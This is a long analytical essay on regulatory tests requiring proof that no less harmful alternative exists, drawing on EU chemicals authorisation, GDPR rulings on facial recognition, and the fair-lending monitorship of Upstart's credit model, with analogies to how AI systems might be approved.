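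The European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025) explains what applicants must now do. They may group products that need the same function at the same level of performance instead of analysing each product separately, but an inspector must be able to tell which group any product belongs to. Phrases such as "various items" or "for demanding sectors" are too broad. Applicants must also justify why they need each function and why they need it at that level. If they say customers would reject a substitute, they must show that they explained the reasons for the change and still could not accommodate the loss of performance.

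A company that says its chrome plating must last 20 years therefore has to show why 10 years would not be enough. The applicant still writes the first description of its needs, but has to support it with evidence.

The Commission checked its pending applications against the judgment and found that 12 lacked an adequate analysis of alternatives. It also missed the Court's deadline for a new decision on chromium trioxide. As a result, from 20 April 2024 the companies covered by the annulled authorisation could keep using the substance without meeting any of the authorisation's conditions. The Court of Justice had avoided this result with the lead pigments.

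### Objections to the test

The most common complaint is that the process is slow. Carlos de Prada, who heads a Spanish campaign against toxic products in the home, told El Español that more than ten years can pass between when a dangerous substance is first identified and when it is restricted (*Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos*, 2026). The Commission reports considerable delays because it receives more applications than it can handle. In the two court cases, it caused some of the delay by approving uses before it had resolved questions about the evidence, and it then had to decide again, which took longer than a prompt refusal would have. The incentives also encourage delay, because an existing user who applied in time loses nothing while the Commission deliberates.

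In October 2023 the Commission also tried to reduce the backlog by asking the chemicals agency to prepare a restriction on chromium trioxide. This would set common rules for all users, so the Commission would not have to decide each application separately. Sagentia Regulatory (2024), a consultancy, noted that this was the first time the Commission had redirected a substance from the authorisation list to the restriction process.

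Another objection is that a substitute may work for some uses and not for others. A pigment that suits a farm trailer may not last in a petrochemical plant. An applicant can deal with this by describing its uses narrowly, so that the Commission can approve one and refuse another. If it groups them together, it risks losing approval even for uses that have no alternative. Some of DCC's customers may have had no alternative, but DCC had not shown which ones, so the refusal covered them too. This is harsh on small users who depend on a supplier's application, although REACH also lets users apply for themselves.

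The competitors who told the Commission that substitutes worked also had an interest in the result, because they stood to gain DCC's customers. But DCC had just as strong an interest in finding no substitutes, and its rivals knew things that neither DCC nor the Commission did. The courts required closer investigation when the evidence conflicts. ClientEarth's *Translating the judgment on lead chromate authorisation into action* (2019) infers that the agency's economic committee must decide which of the two sides' claims are convincing, not just list them. The rivals' claims could also be checked against the long experience of member states that had given up the pigments. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019) welcomed the first judgment partly because companies that develop safer products early ought to profit from it.

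De Prada's other criticism is that manufacturers may switch to a similar but less studied substance, a problem known as regrettable substitution. This criticism is harder to answer. REACH counts an alternative as suitable only if it lowers the overall risk, which should exclude such a substitute, but the risks of a little-studied substance may look smaller than they are.

### Reform in 2026

The Commission promised a full revision of REACH in 2020 but postponed it several times. Its internal scrutiny board rejected a first version in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision, because companies needed legal certainty. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) concluded that changes to the authorisation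 procedure appeared to be no longer under consideration. The Commission intends instead to amend the regulation's technical annexes through a committee of member states, without the Parliament.

The chemical industry's lobby group, Cefic, had asked for this, according to Digi24's *Comisia Europeană vrea să modifice legislația europeană privind siguranța chimicalelor eludând Parlamentul*. Some critics of the industry were also relieved. A ClientEarth adviser warned that a full revision carried a significant risk of dismantling REACH. As of September 2026, the regulation remained fully in force, including the requirement to show that no suitable alternative exists. Two days after Roswall's announcement, the Commission partially granted another application for chromium trioxide, from a French electroplating company (European Commission, 2026).

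### What an AI applicant would have to show

If a legislature copied both routes for AI, the approval body might never consider alternatives to the hospital's unattended discharge system from the first example. That system already stays within the error limit, and if that counts as adequate control, the body must approve it. The stricter route would apply only if the legislature decided that no error rate is safe, as scientists concluded that no level of exposure to the lead pigments is safe.

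On that route, the hospital would have to show that the version in which a clinician confirms each discharge is not a suitable alternative. The only trial of that version was too small to show that it is safer. A US reviewer could usually dismiss the trial for that reason, but under REACH the same uncertainty would probably count against the hospital, which would have to pay for a better trial. That trial would need about 70,000 discharges with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 40 and 15 errors per 100,000 cases at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

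To reject confirmation because it is slower or costs $3 more per case, the hospital would have to show that it cannot absorb the delay or the expense with reasonable effort. If other hospitals already use confirmed discharge but this one has no clinicians at night, it could still get approval with a substitution plan, such as one to recruit night staff within 18 months. A company that sells a rival system could submit its own error rates, and the reviewer would have to investigate them. The reviewer could not approve the unattended system "only where no safer version is workable" and leave the wards to decide where that condition is met.

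All this is demanding but possible for a system with one use. A general-purpose model may draft letters, write software and answer medical questions, and each use has its own alternatives, such as a narrower program, a smaller model or a person. If a developer sorted the known uses into 200 groups with five plausible alternatives each, it would have to make 1,000 comparisons and justify the required performance in every group. The applicants for chromium trioxide had six uses and could not satisfy the Court on most of them. Users also find new uses after release, and one conversation can move between several groups, so an inspector could not always tell how to classify it.

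The developer might answer that the model's function is to do all these things in one product. No narrow tool could then replace it, but this argument brings back the test the Court rejected, under which an alternative must match the original in every respect. A reviewer following *Parliament v Commission* would ask which users need all those functions. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records doesn't need it to write software as well. This is a reason to authorise uses instead of models, and EU rules on AI products already depend heavily on a product's intended purpose. But a reviewer who sees only separate uses has little influence over choices that only the developer can make, such as what data to train on. For those choices, it makes sense to compare the model with other general-purpose models.

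That comparison would raise a problem that rarely arises with chemicals. A substitute for a listed pigment usually needs no authorisation itself, but a rival AI model would need approval under the same test. If two models did the same work and one was clearly safer, the approval body would have to refuse the other, and possibly every model but the safest. That might leave a single supplier until someone released a safer model. A review as slow as the one for the pigments would also be a problem. If developers could sell a model while its application was pending, as DCC could, most models would be obsolete before the body refused them. Otherwise, the delay would amount to a ban.

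## Facial recognition at two French schools: the test of less intrusive means

In the lead pigments case, the applicant had to prove that no suitable alternative existed. European data protection law applies a similar test to the use of personal data, but most organisations carry it out themselves and never have to show anyone the result. In 2019, however, the French privacy regulator reviewed a facial recognition system before two high schools, in Nice and Marseille, were due to try it at their entrances. The regulator objected because the schools could check badges instead.

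### Necessity and prior review

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, lists six legal grounds for processing personal data. Processing includes collecting and storing data. Five of the grounds, such as performing a contract or pursuing a legitimate interest, require the processing to be "necessary"; the sixth is consent. Under the regulation's preamble, an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means. If a less intrusive means would achieve the aim, the organisation may not rely on any of those five grounds, however convenient the processing would be.

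Article 9 gives stronger protection to biometric data, such as a digital map of a face used to identify someone. It bans the use of such data unless an exception applies, such as when the person explicitly consents or the use is necessary for a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

Article 35 requires an organisation to write an impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. In it, the organisation must describe the system, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. The article does not expressly require the organisation to list alternatives, but nobody can judge necessity without considering at least one.

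If the assessment shows that the risk would stay high despite the safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection authority under Article 36. The authority has eight weeks, which it can extend by six, to give written advice if it thinks the plan would break the law, and it can forbid the processing. It does not normally issue a licence, so an organisation that hears nothing may go ahead at its own risk. The organisation itself decides whether the remaining risk is high. If it judges its safeguards sufficient, it does not have to consult the authority, which may not learn of the system until it is in use.

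### The gates at Nice and Marseille

In December 2018 the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur launched a trial with the technology company Cisco at the Ampère school in Marseille and Les Eucalyptus in Nice. Gates would recognise enrolled pupils by their faces, and cameras would follow the movements of pupils and visitors. The council wanted to help staff at the entrance, shorten the checks, prevent impersonation and detect unwanted movements. According to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale, the trial was to involve about 100 volunteers among some 1,000 pupils, and the region's president hoped to extend the system to all its high schools.

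The region submitted the project to the regulator, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), which rejected it on 17 October 2019, as INA's *La CNIL refuse l'installation de caméras à comparaison faciale dans des lycées* (2022) records. AFP's *La Cnil s'oppose à la reconnaissance faciale à l'entrée des lycées* (2019) quotes a statement in which the CNIL called the system neither necessary nor proportionate for pupils who were mostly minors, when the only aim was smoother and safer entry. The CNIL named badge checks as a less intrusive means, according to Fox Rothschild's *France prohibits use of facial recognition technology to control school entry* (2019).

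The opinion was not binding (Statewatch, *French privacy watchdog says facial recognition trial in high schools is illegal*), but the region treated it as a refusal. The region later told a court that the trial could not start without the CNIL's authorisation. An organisation that ignores such an opinion risks a formal ban, so advice given before deployment can have much the same effect as a veto.

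The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2019), a human rights league, a parents' federation and a trade union had already asked the administrative court in Marseille to annul the council's decision. The court's summary of their arguments says they called the data "manifestly excessive" for the purpose, but it does not mention badges (Tribunal administratif de Marseille, 2020). The alternative on record therefore came from the regulator. The region filed its defence a month after the regulator's statement, so it had time to answer.

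On 27 February 2020, the court annulled the decision to launch the trial. It held first that the region had no power to start it, because supervising pupils is the job of head teachers. This alone was enough to make the decision unlawful. The court also rejected the region's reliance on consent. Pupils are under the authority of their school, and the region had planned only a signed form, which did not ensure that pupils or their parents could choose freely.

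Badges came up only when the court considered whether the public-interest exception could justify the trial instead. The region had neither argued nor shown that quicker and safer entry was a public interest of the required kind, or that badge checks, with video surveillance if necessary, would not achieve its aims "sufficiently effectively". The court did not ask for badges to be tested or for figures on queues and borrowed badges. The region had the burden of proof and offered nothing, so the badge alternative counted against it without any evidence of how well badges worked.

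The judgment is therefore a weak precedent on alternatives. Even with better evidence that badges were inadequate, the trial would still have been unlawful because the region lacked the power to run it. The challengers also complained that nobody had carried out an impact assessment before the council's vote, but the court did not need to decide that point.

### Serco's attendance scanners

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules on necessity after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applied them to Serco Leisure, which runs sports centres for local authorities and charitable trusts. Serco recorded its employees' working hours with face scanners at 38 sites, two of which also used fingerprints. The ICO's *Enforcement Notice* (2024) reports 2,283 affected people and about seven million scans.

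No regulator reviewed these scanners in advance. Serco had used them since May 2017, and the investigation began after an ICO employee happened to see one in December 2019. Only two people are known to have complained. Employees who refused to enrol could face disciplinary action, which may explain why so few complained.

The alternatives were cards, fobs and sign-in sheets. Serco had used such methods before and said that employees abused them, sharing cards and leaving them in communal areas at one site and falsifying sheets elsewhere. Serco argued that only biometrics could eliminate this abuse. The ICO did not show that cards resist fraud as well as face scans do, and they probably do not. The ICO replied that Serco had given no figures on how many employees cheated and had not explained why it could not discipline them instead.

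The outcome depended on how the ICO described the purpose. Serco needed to pay people correctly for the hours they worked, and cards do that for honest employees. The ICO treated the elimination of all abuse as "a further benefit", not a necessity. The permit body at Prairie State accepted the applicant's account of the project's purpose, but the ICO separated Serco's need from the extra advantages of the scanners. The ICO ordered Serco to stop using them within three months and to destroy the data it had no legal duty to keep. It also issued notices to Serco's Jersey company and seven trusts, according to its *Serco Leisure Operating Limited and relevant associated Trusts* (2024).

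### Bunnings and the repeat offenders

Australian privacy law uses a similar test, and a company with better evidence won a case under it. Inside Retail's *Tribunal partially overturns ruling on Bunnings privacy breach* reports that the hardware chain Bunnings tried facial recognition in one store in November 2018 and used it in 62 stores from January 2019 until November 2021. Cameras compared the face of everyone who came in with a database of people whom Bunnings considered a risk because of past crime or violence. *Bunnings determination*, a factsheet from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, estimates that the system captured the faces of hundreds of thousands of people.

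Bunnings had not asked its customers for consent. It relied on an exception for companies that suspect unlawful activity and reasonably believe that they need the data to take appropriate action. In 2024 the Privacy Commissioner rejected this defence. According to DMAW Lawyers' *Bunnings, Biometrics and the APPs*, she pointed out that Bunnings already had guards, staff training, ordinary cameras, banning notices and contacts with the police. Facial recognition could identify only people already in the database, a small share of all offenders.

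The Administrative Review Tribunal reversed her on this point in February 2026. It asked whether Bunnings reasonably believed it needed the system, which is easier to show than objective necessity. Bunnings also had the kind of evidence that Serco lacked. Its records showed that staff in a store faced threats or abuse at least every two to three days. Store managers testified, without challenge, that the system had a dramatic effect, and security experts knew of no other measure that would consistently identify repeat offenders. The stores were large, customers could drive into them, and the shelves held axes and screwdrivers. The system also took about four milliseconds to delete the data of anyone who did not match.

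The Commissioner and the tribunal assessed the alternatives against different tasks. The Commissioner looked at reducing crime in the stores as a whole, to which guards and cameras plainly contribute. The tribunal looked at recognising known offenders as they walked in. It found that facial recognition worked because it could check nearly every face, and that no less intrusive measure could do the same. That is true, but almost any surveillance system will pass this test if the reviewer defines the task as what only that system can do. The tribunal's answer is more persuasive because Bunnings had shown that this narrow task mattered, since removing known offenders early led to fewer violent incidents than confronting them after a theft.

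The tribunal still agreed with the Commissioner that Bunnings had not told customers clearly enough and should have carried out a formal risk assessment beforehand. The Commissioner did not appeal, but in the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* she told retailers not to treat the ruling as "a green light".

The next dispute involves a less serious problem, refund fraud. The retailer Kmart used facial recognition against it in 28 stores from 2020 to 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Australia's OAIC rules on Kmart's use of facial recognition*. In August 2025 the Commissioner found that Kmart had less intrusive ways to deal with it. The tribunal will hear Kmart's challenge in early 2027.

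### Equally well, or well enough

These disputes do not settle how well the alternative has to work. Suppose ten people a day enter a school with someone else's badge, and a face-recognition gate that scans 1,000 people would reduce this to one. Badges fail the test if the alternative must work as well as the gate, but they pass if it only has to work well enough and the school can tolerate ten wrongful entries a day.

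The Court of Justice of the European Union has used both standards. In *Schwarz* (2013), a case about fingerprints in passports, it looked for a less intrusive measure that was "sufficiently effective" and knew of none. In *TK* (2019), a case about security cameras in a Romanian block of flats, it asked whether the owners could reasonably protect themselves "as effectively" by other means. They had already tried an entry system with an intercom and magnetic cards, and it had not been enough. The case suggests that trying an alternative provides good evidence of whether it is adequate.

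The standard also depends on the legal ground. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the Court held that a company relying on a contract must show that no "workable" less intrusive alternative exists, while one relying on a legitimate interest must show that it could not reasonably achieve its aim "just as effectively" by other means. Requiring the alternative to be equally effective helped the authorities in *Landeshauptstadt Wiesbaden* (2024), a case about fingerprints on identity cards. The Court accepted that a photograph alone would be less effective, because age, illness or surgery can change a face.

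*Mousse*, decided in January 2025, reached the opposite result. The French rail company SNCF Connect made online customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame", partly to address them politely. The Court held that a neutral greeting was a workable alternative. The company also said it needed the information for night trains with carriages reserved for one gender, but this did not justify asking every passenger.

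Regulators' guidance also varies. In its 2024 draft guidelines on legitimate interests, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, asked whether the alternative is "just as effective". The test in the CNIL's 2019 guidance on facial recognition, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *French Supervisory Authority publishes guidance on facial recognition*, is only whether less intrusive means would be appropriate. The OAIC's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), issued in July after the Bunnings ruling, expressly rejects a requirement of equal effectiveness. Under that guide, a retailer must consider any less intrusive method that it could "practically and effectively" use towards the same outcome. The guide cites the tribunal for this, although in the passage it quotes, the tribunal found that the alternatives "could not achieve the same outcome".

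The strict wording matters less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, the reviewer can ask whether the alternative serves the real purpose equally well and ignore any extra advantages of the technology, as the ICO did. Second, a system that passes the necessity test must still be proportionate. At the school, the reviewer would have to decide whether nine fewer wrongful entries a day justify scanning 1,000 faces, and could still refuse. Under the "well enough" standard, the reviewer can reach the same result sooner, but someone has to decide how many wrongful entries a school can tolerate, and none of these authorities has set such a figure. EU chemicals law is clearer, since the Court held there that an alternative may be suitable even if it performs less well.

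### Why the comparison is usually with no AI

In all these cases, the main alternative was older and simpler than AI. ActuIA's *The CNIL opposes the use of smart cameras to estimate customers' age* describes a similar case, in which tobacco shops scanned customers' faces to estimate whether they were adults. In a July 2025 position, the CNIL found this neither necessary nor proportionate. Checking an identity card is simpler and also more accurate, because the cameras only estimate age.

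The test leads to such comparisons because it measures intrusion, and the surest way to reduce intrusion is not to collect the data at all. Badges and identity cards are familiar, so a regulator can point to them without commissioning a study. The regulator would need to know how the product works internally to propose a better face-recognition system, and it has little reason to look for one if badges are good enough.

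Reviewers do compare AI designs when they ask where the data should be kept. Under the CNIL's 2019 rules on biometric entry systems at work, an employer must first explain why badges or passwords are not enough. It must then, by default, let employees keep their own face or fingerprint templates. In 2024, at the CNIL's request, the European Data Protection Board compared four ways of storing the face templates of airline passengers who volunteer for quicker boarding. It found that only two could comply, storing the template on the passenger's device or in a central database that only the passenger's key can unlock. But the Board was applying the GDPR's rules on security, storage and data protection by design, not the necessity test. The Marseille court never considered a gate that checks faces against templates kept by the pupils, which could have stopped them from lending each other badges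 without a central store of faces.

For the hospital in the first example, the necessity test would miss the most important alternative, which is to have a clinician confirm each discharge. That version causes fewer serious errors than the unattended one, but it is no less intrusive because it reads the same patient records.

Under the test, a reviewer would instead check whether the software needs the whole record. Suppose a version without access to psychiatric notes makes 42 serious errors per 100,000 cases rather than 40. If the alternative must work just as well, the hospital may keep using the notes. If the alternative only has to stay within a limit of 50, the hospital must leave the notes out, and two more patients in every 100,000 suffer a serious error. A reviewer who looks only at intrusiveness can therefore choose a design that is less safe.

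Other parts of the GDPR could still give grounds for involving the clinician. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, and a discharge from hospital probably counts. The impact assessment must also cover safeguards against physical harm, so a reviewer could ask why the hospital had not included the clinician's confirmation among them.

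## Upstart's lending model: a reviewer's search for a less discriminatory version

A better version of an AI system usually does not exist until somebody builds it, whereas badges were already available as an alternative to face scanners. Between 2020 and 2024, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax searched for a better version of the AI model that Upstart, an American company, provides to help banks decide who gets a personal loan and at what interest rate. As an outside reviewer, the firm could not approve or forbid the model, but it had access to Upstart's data and trained versions that the company had not proposed. One version would have approved more Black applicants but been slightly less accurate, and the two sides never agreed on whether the loss of accuracy was small enough.

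### The rule on less discriminatory alternatives

US law bans two kinds of discrimination in lending, housing and employment. Disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact can arise without that intent, when a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Courts traditionally decide disparate-impact claims in three steps.

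1. The person who sues shows that the practice disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The business shows that the practice serves a legitimate need, such as predicting which borrowers will default.
3. The practice is still unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need.

The third step creates a substantive duty, since a lender that refuses a suitable alternative breaks the law. But in court, the person who sues normally has to prove that such an alternative exists. Under EU chemicals law, the applicant has to prove that there isn't one.

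Courts have not always allocated this burden in the same way. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) traces the history through employment cases. After the Supreme Court created the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an appeals court required employers to show that no acceptable alternative would do the job equally well with less racial impact. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court described a separate third step, in which the person complaining could put forward an alternative. In June 1989, *Wards Cove v. Atonio* made that step harder for the person complaining. Congress responded in 1991 by restoring the law on alternatives as it had stood the day before *Wards Cove*, but did not explain what that law was.

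### Why equally accurate models can treat groups differently

Suppose 2,000 people apply for loans of the same size, half from group A and half from group B. In group A, 800 would repay, and in group B, 700 would. The table compares two invented versions of a lending model. Each makes 300 mistakes, so both are 85 per cent accurate.

| | Version X | Version Y |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: good borrowers refused | 50 | 100 |
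| Group A: defaulters approved | 100 | 50 |
| Group A: total approved | 850 | 750 |
| Group B: good borrowers refused | 120 | 70 |
| Group B: defaulters approved | 30 | 80 |
| Group B: total approved | 610 | 710 |
| Loans made | 1,460 | 1,460 |
| Loans that default | 130 | 130 |
| Group B's approval rate divided by group A's | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The lender makes the same number of loans and has the same number of defaults with either version, so it could switch from X to Y at no cost. But a developer who measures only accuracy has no reason to prefer Y, or even to notice the difference.

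Computer scientists call this "model multiplicity". Black and colleagues explain that models with the same error rate can distribute their mistakes among people differently. Developers routinely produce such variants when they add or remove a variable, fill in missing data differently or change a training setting.

The model's mistakes leave room for a change. A perfect model would approve 800 people in group A and 700 in group B, a ratio of 0.875, and closing that gap would require errors. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) calculate where this conflict between accuracy and equal approval rates begins. In the example, equal rates require at least 100 mistakes, so they are possible at any accuracy up to 95 per cent. A lender whose model is 85 per cent accurate therefore cannot argue that a fairer one is mathematically impossible. It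 may still be unable to find one, because it has to decide before it knows who will repay.

Version Y is also worse for some people in group B, because it approves 50 more who will default, and a default harms the borrower as well as the lender.

### The agreement with Upstart

Upstart's model estimates how likely a borrower is to default or to repay early, using information that traditional lenders ignore, including education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that borrowers who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed the findings. That December it signed an agreement with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). The three parties appointed Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor to test the model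 and look for less discriminatory versions that would predict just as well.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, came closer to being an approval body. In November 2020 it gave Upstart a "no-action letter", which offered some protection from enforcement on certain conditions. Upstart had to announce significant changes to the model in advance and research approaches that might produce less discriminatory models. The research duty was procedural, because Upstart did not have to adopt what it found. In June 2022 the CFPB ended the letter at the request of Upstart, which wanted to change its model without waiting for a review.

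Upstart changed how it used education before the monitor began testing. It switched from grouping colleges by their students' admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80 per cent of students belonged to one minority group did not rank lower on average. The monitor tested only the revised model, so its reports do not show whether these changes helped.

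### Measuring the disparities

Lenders usually do not know the race of people who apply for personal loans, so the monitor used estimates based on surnames and addresses. Someone with an estimated 50 per cent chance of being Black and a 50 per cent chance of being white counted as half an applicant in each group.

The monitor then divided each group's approval rate by a comparison group's, as in the last row of the table above. It searched for alternatives if the ratio was below 0.90 and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. Employment regulators often use a looser threshold of 0.80, but Relman Colfax argued in its second report, in November 2021, that a stricter threshold suits automated models because a modeller can change an input and measure the effect.

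A threshold also keeps trivial disparities from blocking large improvements. In the report's hypothetical, an alternative raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A rule against any worsening would exclude this alternative, but the monitor could accept it because the ratio for women stays well above 0.90.

Among applicants in the first quarter of 2021, only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Women were also approved less often than men, but by a smaller margin. Later data gave the same result for Black applicants, although the public reports omit the exact ratios. The monitor found that differences in interest rates stayed below its threshold, and it found no evidence that any single variable was a proxy for race. It treated the low ratio as a reason to search for a less discriminatory model, not as proof of a violation.

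### Two candidate models

The third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), describes the search. Software tried many combinations of Upstart's variables, leaving some out each time, and adjusted the training settings. The monitor measured the accuracy and approval ratios of each new version. Under its rules, it could not recommend a version that created a significant new disparity for another group or predicted one group's risk much less accurately, but it never checked the second condition for the version it favoured. The search covered only some of the possible alternatives, because the monitor did not collect new kinds of data or ask whether Upstart should be predicting something else.

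Most versions were too inaccurate or did not reduce the disparities. The report focuses on two, Model 2 and Model 4. It measures error in points on a confidential scale that Upstart uses.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Additional error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
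| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either model would have increased Upstart's income. The banks and investors who supply the money would have borne the losses. But the profit figures assume that the original model's predictions were correct, and the monitor had found that this model overestimated defaults. There was also no evidence on how well the people Upstart had refused would have repaid.

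The monitor also checked whether the new loans would go to people who could not repay them. Model 2 identified future defaulters as well as the original did. Model 4 missed more of them, although it wrongly flagged fewer people who would repay. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2 but not Model 4.

The monitor never formally recommended either alternative, because Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was finished. It could only advise the company to apply the same method to later versions. A regulator that took this long to compare AI models would often be judging models that were no longer in use.

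### How much accuracy a lender must give up

Model 2 was slightly less accurate on Upstart's scale, so its legal status depended on how well an alternative has to work. Some courts require an "equally effective" alternative, although at least one has read this as "comparable" rather than identical. Under the official commentary on the federal credit rules at the time, the test was whether other means could "reasonably" meet the lender's need equally well. European privacy law has the same ambiguity, as the disputes over face scanners showed.

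The monitor based its answer on the uncertainty in Upstart's own model. If Upstart repeated its accuracy tests on similar data, the average error would fall within ten points of the reported figure about 68 per cent of the time. Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it put the model into use, so an alternative whose average error was within the same ten points should count as meeting the company's needs. Model 2's average error was within that range.

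Upstart compared the two models on the same data and rejected the alternative, which did worse. It said it depended more on accuracy than an ordinary bank does, because it sells predictions to lenders and investors who can take their money elsewhere.

The two methods can give opposite answers on the same evidence. Suppose an existing model makes 300 mistakes on 2,000 applicants and an alternative makes 314. The models disagree about 40 applicants, and the existing model is right about 27 of them. If the models were equally accurate, a split this uneven would occur only about 4 per cent of the time, so Upstart's method would reject the alternative. But the existing model's number of mistakes would typically vary by about 16 from one sample of 2,000 to another. The alternative's 14 extra mistakes are within that range, so the monitor's method would accept it.

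Upstart's method is better at showing which model is more accurate. A difficult group of applicants raises both models' errors, so the variation in one model's results is a poor guide to the gap between them. But the legal question is whether the gap matters to the business, and a significance test cannot settle that, because with enough data a lender can detect a difference too small to affect anyone.

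A related weakness is that the monitor's range shrinks as the amount of testing grows. If the monitor had used 15 rounds of testing, the minimum in Upstart's own procedure, instead of five, the range would have been about five points, and Model 2 would only just have passed. The loss a lender must accept should not depend on how many tests it runs. A limit set in money would make more sense, like the one the nuclear regulator uses when it screens safety equipment by cost. Someone would then have to decide whether a 3.6 per cent fall in expected profit is acceptable, and neither the courts nor the regulators had set a figure.

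The monitor had more evidence that the loss in accuracy was unimportant. It trained a simplified version of the original model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This suggests that small differences in accuracy can disappear in use. But the monitor had used later data to choose which variables to drop, which may have helped the alternative.

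The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records an impasse over the monitor's range. Upstart would not accept it, and the monitor conceded that a court might agree with Upstart. Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and a search for alternatives whenever it finds a significant disparity. Because of the cost, it planned to use its most advanced search technique mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80.

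Relman Colfax, the monitor, warned that lenders who insist on equal accuracy will "rarely if ever" adopt an alternative. Developers tune a model to score well on one measure, so a version chosen partly for fairness will usually score a little lower. Upstart said its own approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but Relman Colfax did not verify this. The final report does not identify a less discriminatory model that Upstart adopted because of the search.

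### What a search can and cannot find

Someone who already has the data can always construct a model that looks better than the lender's. Laufer and colleagues demonstrate this with a deliberately absurd rule that approves everyone known to have repaid in one dataset and everyone in a second dataset. The rule is perfectly accurate on the first and treats all groups equally on the second, but it is useless for new applicants. A court therefore cannot rely on measured results alone and must ask whether the alternative can reasonably be expected to do as well on new applicants, which is harder to show for a very complex model.

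Their paper also proves that finding an alternative can be "NP-hard", meaning that no known method solves the problem efficiently in every case. This gives lenders less of an excuse than it seems to, because the paper also shows that a lender with full information about its applicants could efficiently get very close to the least discriminatory model. A lender that has searched properly should therefore have missed, at most, a slightly better version.

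Laufer and colleagues tested what a simple search achieves by training 10,000 variants of each of several models on public data. They repeatedly sampled up to 100 variants, picked the one with the smallest gap in approval rates on one set of people, and tested it on another set. With census data on incomes, the search reduced the gap by about one percentage point for one type of model and slightly improved accuracy. For another type, it reduced the gap by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy. With a much smaller German credit dataset, the search produced no reliable improvement.

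The chosen variant was the fairest one on the new data only 37 per cent of the time in the first of these tests, and less than 2 per cent of the time with the German data. An honest lender will therefore reject some models that later turn out to be less discriminatory, and Laufer and colleagues advise against punishing it for that.

Lenders also worry that a search might never end, as Judge Posner did about air permits. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stopping rule. The lender estimates the cost of training another model and the value of reducing disparity. If a model costs $500 to train and a reduction of one percentage point is worth $100,000 (invented figures), the lender stops when the next model is expected to reduce disparity by less than 0.005 points. The method gives a statistical upper limit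 on that expected gain, which the lender can show to a court. In tests on credit and housing data, each additional model reduced disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than ten.

This largely answers the objection about endless retraining, but it does not show that the lender has tried the right kinds of models. A lender could stop after 60 versions of a model that uses college test scores and never try one without them.

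### Who has to search

Black and colleagues argue that companies should have a duty to search for less discriminatory alternatives before they deploy a model with disparate effects, and to adopt what they find. Developers already train many versions to find the most accurate one, so comparing disparities as well takes little extra work. The people who sue usually lack the data, and according to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), straightforward ways of finding an alternative require the trained model, a large part of its training data, or both. The proposed duty has a precedent in federal guidelines from 1978, under which employers are expected to look for less discriminatory alternatives when they validate a hiring test.

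The civil rights groups in the Upstart case took a similar view. Together with Upstart and the monitor, they recommended that all lenders test their models routinely and that regulators explain when a lender must adopt an alternative. Upstart thus agreed that lenders should search for alternatives, but it disagreed with the monitor about what lenders must do with the results.

Other lenders are also divided, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Most of those who described a search said that their firms remove one variable at a time and retrain the model. A few firms train thousands of versions and choose the fairest one that performs within 1 or 2 per cent of the original. Many developers refuse to accept any loss of performance. One lawyer saw no obligation to make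 "unprofitable decisions". Executives can also overrule staff who recommend an alternative.

Some interviewees found this inconsistent, because the same lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or even 5 per cent before they retrain it. That tolerance is strong evidence against a lender that calls a smaller loss unacceptable. It also suggests that a reviewer should ask how much deterioration the applicant already tolerates for other reasons.

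The ban on disparate treatment complicates the search because many lenders fear that using racial data to choose a model could itself be illegal. They therefore keep the data away from the people who build models. One engineer described being told to change a model without being allowed to see what was wrong with it. Lenders also avoid some newer techniques for reducing disparities because regulators have never clearly approved them.

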